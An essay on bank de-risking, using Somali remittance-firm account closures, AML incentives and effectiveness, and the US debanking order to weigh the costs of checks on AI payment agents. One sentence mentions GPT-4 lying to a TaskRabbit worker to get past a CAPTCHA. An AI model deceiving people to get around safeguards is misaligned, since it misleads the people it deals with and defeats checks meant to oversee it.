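A spending alert costs an honest customer almost nothing. Identity checks and monitoring cost more, and a bank can avoid much of the expense by refusing the customers who need the most checking. When a bank drops a whole class of customers without assessing each one, this is called de-risking. Banks have dropped charities, smaller foreign banks and, most visibly, firms that send migrants' money home. The account closures that affected Somalia are a well-documented example.

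### How Somali money-transfer firms lost their banks

Somalia had no functioning banking system in the early 2010s, so Somalis abroad sent money through specialist transfer firms. *The banks have closed a cash lifeline worth more than foreign aid* (Hammond, 2015) describes the process. A sender takes cash or a debit card to a local branch, shows proof of identity, gives the name, phone number and address of the relative receiving the money, and pays a fee of usually no more than 5%. The firm pools these payments in its own bank account and sends the money on, often through partners in Dubai, until an agent in Somalia can pay the relative in dollars. The firm knows who each sender is, but its bank may see only large pooled transfers to a country with an active terrorist group.

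Oxfam's *Hanging by a Thread* put remittances to Somalia at about $1.3 billion a year, more than the country received in humanitarian aid, development aid and foreign investment combined. The UK Government's *UK-Somalia Remittance Factsheet* (2015) cited an older World Bank estimate that 40% of Somalis relied on remittances for basic needs.

The Center for Global Development (2015), a Washington think tank, traced the closures. Sunrise Community Banks, the largest provider of accounts for transfers from the United States to Somalia, closed them in 2011. HSBC stopped banking transfer firms in 2012, the year it agreed to pay $1.9 billion to settle a US case about its weak anti-money-laundering controls. In spring 2013, Barclays gave more than 140 British transfer firms 60 days' notice that it would close their accounts. According to the Africa Research Institute, it planned to keep only 19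 of its 165 transfer-firm clients.

Dahabshiil, a Somali transfer firm with about 100,000 customers in Britain, sued Barclays, arguing that the bank dominated the market for banking services to such firms and was abusing its position. On November 5, 2013, the High Court ordered Barclays to keep serving Dahabshiil until a trial, according to Brick Court Chambers' *International money remitter wins interim injunction against Barclays* (2013). The judge found the claim serious enough to try but did not decide whether Barclays had broken competition law. According to Bristows' *High Court grants injunctions against Barclays in a non-FRAND competition case*, Dahabshiil had found no comparable bank and damages paid later could not make up for the harm, whereas Barclays was unlikely to lose money by waiting.

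FinTech Futures' *Barclays loses High Court battle on remittance closures* reported that Barclays insisted it had made a legitimate decision based on "the well-known risks of money laundering and terrorist financing". The injunction gave Dahabshiil some time, but by autumn 2014 Barclays had left the remittance business completely. Many of the other firms had gained only an extra month or two.

Merchants Bank of California handled 60% to 80% of the money sent from the United States to Somalia, according to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2015). In June 2014, its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), ordered it to stop processing transfers for money-transfer firms unless it could monitor individual transactions and reasonably ensure that the money had legitimate sources and uses. In November, the OCC announced that it did not encourage banks to drop whole categories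 of customers and expected them to judge each transfer firm separately. Merchants closed its remaining accounts for these firms in February 2015 anyway. The June order probably mattered more to Merchants than the November announcement, because a bank in California can hardly establish what a family in Somalia does with $200 in cash.

### What happened to fees and transfers

The closures disrupted the flow of money but did not stop it. Traders who moved thousands of dollars at a time were the first to run short of cash, according to Garowe Online's *Somalis panic as cash flow dries up after U.S. remittance lifeline cut*. In March 2015, the UK Government called the British market "fragile" but "resilient" and reported that firms had found ways to keep operating. Some American firms moved money outside the banking system, where the authorities find it harder to trace.

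Nobody knows how much the American account closures raised fees. The Center for Global Development pointed out that the World Bank began collecting prices from American firms that send money to Somalia only after the closures. Average remittance costs worldwide were falling at the time, although the think tank heard reports of weaker competition on some routes.

Researchers have better data on a later round of closures. Mohamed (2025), in *Essays on Remittances in Conflict-affected and Fragile States*, analysed 7.2 million transfers that about 231,000 people made through three Somali firms between 2017 and 2023. Banks closed or restricted transfer firms' accounts in Canada in 2018 and in Norway in 2019. Mohamed compared customers in those countries with customers in places that had no closures at the time. In the month of the closures, customers in Canada and Norway sent about 8% less than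 expected. The gap was under 3% a month later and had disappeared by the second month. An average customer sent about $680 a month from Canada and $800 from Norway, so the 8% fall meant roughly $55 to $65 less for the family that month.

The Canadian dollar weakened at the same time as the Canadian closures, which may explain part of the fall. The data also come from three firms that stayed in business. Customers of firms that closed may have switched to these three, which would make the closures look less harmful than they were. Still, the quick recovery suggests that people who badly want to send money will find a way if even a few firms survive. An AI agent's owner could be just as persistent, so closing accounts may not be enough to stop agents.

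The transfer firms have recovered much less than the flow of money. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Stricter measures targeting remittance companies* reports that British banks still refuse them accounts, almost always citing "a lack of risk appetite". British rules require these firms to protect customers' money in a dedicated bank account or through insurance, but only one insurance broker openly offered the cover, and it was reportedly reluctant to work with firms serving Somalia.

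Banks in poorer countries can lose access in a similar way. They make international payments through correspondent banks, which hold accounts for them abroad and pay on their behalf. The Bank for International Settlements reported that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. AML rules were probably one cause among several, and the Center for Global Development did not attribute the whole decline to them. FATF acknowledged the wider problem in a 2021 review of its standards' unintended consequences, which covered de-risking, financial exclusion and undue pressure on charities.

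### Why a bank drops lawful customers

The Center for Global Development found that the total value of American anti-money-laundering fines rose about tenfold in the five years to 2014, with most of the money coming from sanctions cases. Regulators had also begun to penalise compliance officers personally. An officer who keeps a risky customer gains very little and may lose their career if something goes wrong.

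Suppose a bank serves 100 transfer firms, and each brings in £6,000 a year. The bank spends £5,000 a year checking each one. It believes that five of the firms are careless, though it does not know which, and that each careless firm has a 2% chance a year of causing a fine. If the fine is £300,000, the expected cost is

5 × 2% × £300,000 = £30,000 a year,

or £300 for each of the 100 accounts. If regulators raise the fine to £3 million, the expected cost rises to £3,000 per account.

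| Per account, per year | Fine of £300,000 | Fine of £3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Cost of checks | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Expected fines | £300 | £3,000 |
| Result for the bank | £700 profit | £2,000 loss |

With the larger fine, the bank saves £200,000 a year by closing all 100 accounts, although 95 of the firms have done nothing wrong. It would keep those 95, which would earn it £95,000 a year, if it could identify the careless five for less than £950 per firm screened. If each firm has 1,000 customers who then pay an extra £40 a year to send money, the closures cost those customers £4 million a year, which the bank has no reason to include in its decision.

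Regulators raise fines to make banks check customers more carefully, and larger fines do make banks check profitable customers more carefully. A bank will pay for a thorough investigation of a customer worth £5 million a year, but it is easier to drop one worth £6,000. The rules can therefore be hardest on small, lawful businesses, while rich and dangerous clients can still find a bank.

### How much criminal money the rules stop

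These harms might be justified if the rules prevented a lot of crime. The usual measure is the share of criminal money that the authorities seize. The United Nations put it at 0.2% worldwide in 2011, and Europol estimated 1.1% for Europe in 2016, according to interest.co.nz. In *Anti-money laundering* (2020), Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, put it at about 0.1%. Pol estimated that the authorities intercept $3 billion of the $3 trillion that criminals make each year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance.

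All these percentages rest on weak data. Criminals do not report their income, so the $3 trillion is a rough guess, and Pol calls the data "poorly validated". The seizure rate also leaves out crime that the rules deter, which is much of their purpose. If a drug dealer gives up because he cannot bank his cash, the rules have succeeded but the authorities have seized nothing. In his earlier paper *Uncomfortable truths*, Pol used the seizure rate only as an interim stand-in for effectiveness. He later argued that governments had never set a measurable target for reducing crime, so nobody can check the rules against one.

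Defenders of the rules can reply that the main benefit is deterrence, which leaves no record. They may well be right. If Pol's figures are roughly right and each dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the rules would pay for themselves by reducing criminal income from $3.3 trillion to $3 trillion. That is a fall of about 9%, which is not absurd. The fall would have to be larger to make up for the harm to excluded customers, but could be smaller if crimes such as human trafficking do far more harm than the income from them suggests.

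In a 2025 study, the criminologists Peter Reuter and Mirko Nazzari found no evidence that money laundering had declined since the system began in 1989, according to Tucker, in *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*. They did find that banks' reports had helped police catch many drug dealers. Finding no evidence of a decline doesn't show that none occurred, and laundering might have grown much more without the rules. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, also considered the American system expensive and apparently far from effective, but conceded that its effects are hard to measure.

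People who work in the field share some of these doubts. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026) reports on an October meeting of about 170 officials, bankers, academics and others in Vilnius. It describes compliance spending of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, small recorded confiscations and a preventive effect that "goes unmeasured". It also cites legal uncertainty as encouraging de-risking. Participants were more positive about anti-scam centres in Hong Kong and Singapore, where bank staff and police sit together and can stop a payment before the money leaves. They wanted to judge such partnerships by money frozen, cases opened and assets recovered.

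Governments could repeat the mistake of starting without a measure of success when they introduce controls on AI agents. Before requiring banks to check agents, a government could record how often agents cause harm through payments and how many lawful customers lose their accounts. Without those records, it might know after ten years how much the banks had spent, but not whether the checks had reduced harm or caused more lawful customers to lose their accounts.

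### The American campaign against debanking

In the United States, conservatives and crypto companies have complained for years that banks close accounts for political reasons, a practice they call debanking. On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against "politicized or unlawful debanking". Cooley's *Executive Order Guarantees Efforts Against Debanking Will Continue* (2025) explains that this means restricting services or worsening their terms because of a customer's political or religious beliefs, or because of lawful business activities that the financial firm objects to.

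The order told banking regulators to remove "reputational risk" from their guidance and examination manuals, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). Vullo, the New York regulator, had cited that risk when she wrote to banks and insurers about the NRA. Regulators must also look for banks that have engaged in politicised debanking, and can fine them.

American banks now risk an investigation if they close the wrong account and a fine if they keep a suspicious customer. In June 2026, news reports revealed that federal prosecutors in Washington had subpoenaed several of the largest banks for the names of people who had allegedly lost accounts for political reasons and for the banks' explanations, according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026* (2026). The government has also kept punishing weak anti-money-laundering checks. In March, FinCEN fined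 Canaccord Genuity, a securities firm, $80 million for failing to detect suspicious customers in time. It was FinCEN's largest penalty against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

The order would probably do little to stop banks from blocking AI agents. A bank that suspends an agent because it cannot identify the owner, or because the agent is stealing, is not acting for political reasons. The order also would not have protected most of the Somali transfer firms, since Barclays dropped them over the risk of financial crime. Nor would it protect a small company that loses its account because checking its agents costs the bank more than the account earns.

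A company would have a better case if its bank's managers disapproved of AI and therefore refused to serve any business that sells AI agents. The executive order's definition of debanking also covers imposing worse terms, so a very low spending cap set for political reasons might count. However, Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) lists the regulators of banks, savings associations and credit unions among the agencies that must act. Those regulators have much less power over card networks, which could still exclude agents under their own rules.

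The subpoenas may have more effect than the order's definition. A bank that expects prosecutors to ask why it closed an account will want a written reason for each closure, which would help customers who have done nothing wrong. It may also hesitate to close the account of someone whose agent looks dangerous. Declining a single payment carries less legal risk and lets the customer keep the account, so banks might reasonably do that first.

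### What tighter checks on agents could cost

The evidence from Somali transfers and bank closures concerns people, so any estimate of the harm stricter rules for AI agents would do is a prediction. Tucker interviewed Alida, a retired woman in Maryland who was mistakenly flagged after somebody deposited a suspicious $10,000 cheque in her account. The bank closed the account, and no other bank in the state would take her. She could not receive her social security payments and had to borrow from her daughters. Clearing her name took 16 months and a lawyer, and the bank never explained what it had done.

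Customers may attract similar suspicion when their agents' payments look automated. Suppose a bank has a million customers and 500 of them run harmful agents. If 10,000 others use agents for lawful shopping, a system that flags all automated behaviour will flag 10,500 people, and one in 21 of them will be running a harmful agent. If lawful use grows to 200,000 customers, the proportion falls to one in 401. At £30 per review, the cost of finding each harmful agent rises from £630 to about £12,000. The bank would then have to find a better signal, ignore most of the flags or ban agents.

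Registering lawful agents would help separate them from unlawful ones, but the cost per user would be higher for small developers. If certification costs $20,000 a year, a company with a million users pays two cents per user, while a developer with 400 users pays $50 per user. A volunteer who publishes an open-source agent may have no income and no company to register. The Center for Global Development saw the same problem in anti-money-laundering rules, whose complexity is hardest on small firms and newcomers and tends to reduce competition. A know-your-agent scheme could leave most people choosing among agents from a few large companies.

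Exempting small payments would spare many of these people. FATF lets banks do simpler checks where the risk is low. This works fairly well against money laundering, because launderers need to move large sums, but badly against terrorism, because an attack can cost very little. Agents that cost little to run create the same problem. The agent in the earlier example spends about $240 a month on its model, and 78% of the transfers in Mohamed's data were for $200 or less. A rule strict enough to catch that agent by the size of its payments would also catch most of the people sending money to their families.

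Disabled people who find it hard to use a keyboard or read a screen might rely on an agent to order groceries and pay bills. If shops and banks refuse unregistered agents, these customers may again need another person's help to buy food. CAPTCHAs shut out people with poor sight, which is why GPT-4's lie to the TaskRabbit worker was believable. The fingerprint or face scan that Marino and Juels suggest for unusual payments could also be difficult for someone who cannot hold a phone steady. Banks could accept a spoken confirmation or a phone call instead, though they would have to guard against cloned voices.

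Checks on agents would also give banks much more personal information. A card statement shows a shop and an amount, but an agent's mandate might show that the customer asked for an addiction clinic within 30 miles that costs less than $200. The agent's provider could keep the mandate and tell the bank only whether a payment fits it. That would protect the customer's privacy, but the bank could no longer judge for itself whether the agent was behaving strangely.

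Some customers may respond to such checks by leaving. Jeff Rowes, a lawyer for money-transfer businesses near the Mexican border, told Tucker that his clients were losing business because federal rules made them identify people who sent even modest sums and report them to the government. As their lawyer, he has an interest in saying this, and some of the lost customers were probably criminals. But if lawful users of agents react the same way, many will move to self-hosted wallets, and banks will no longer see their payments.
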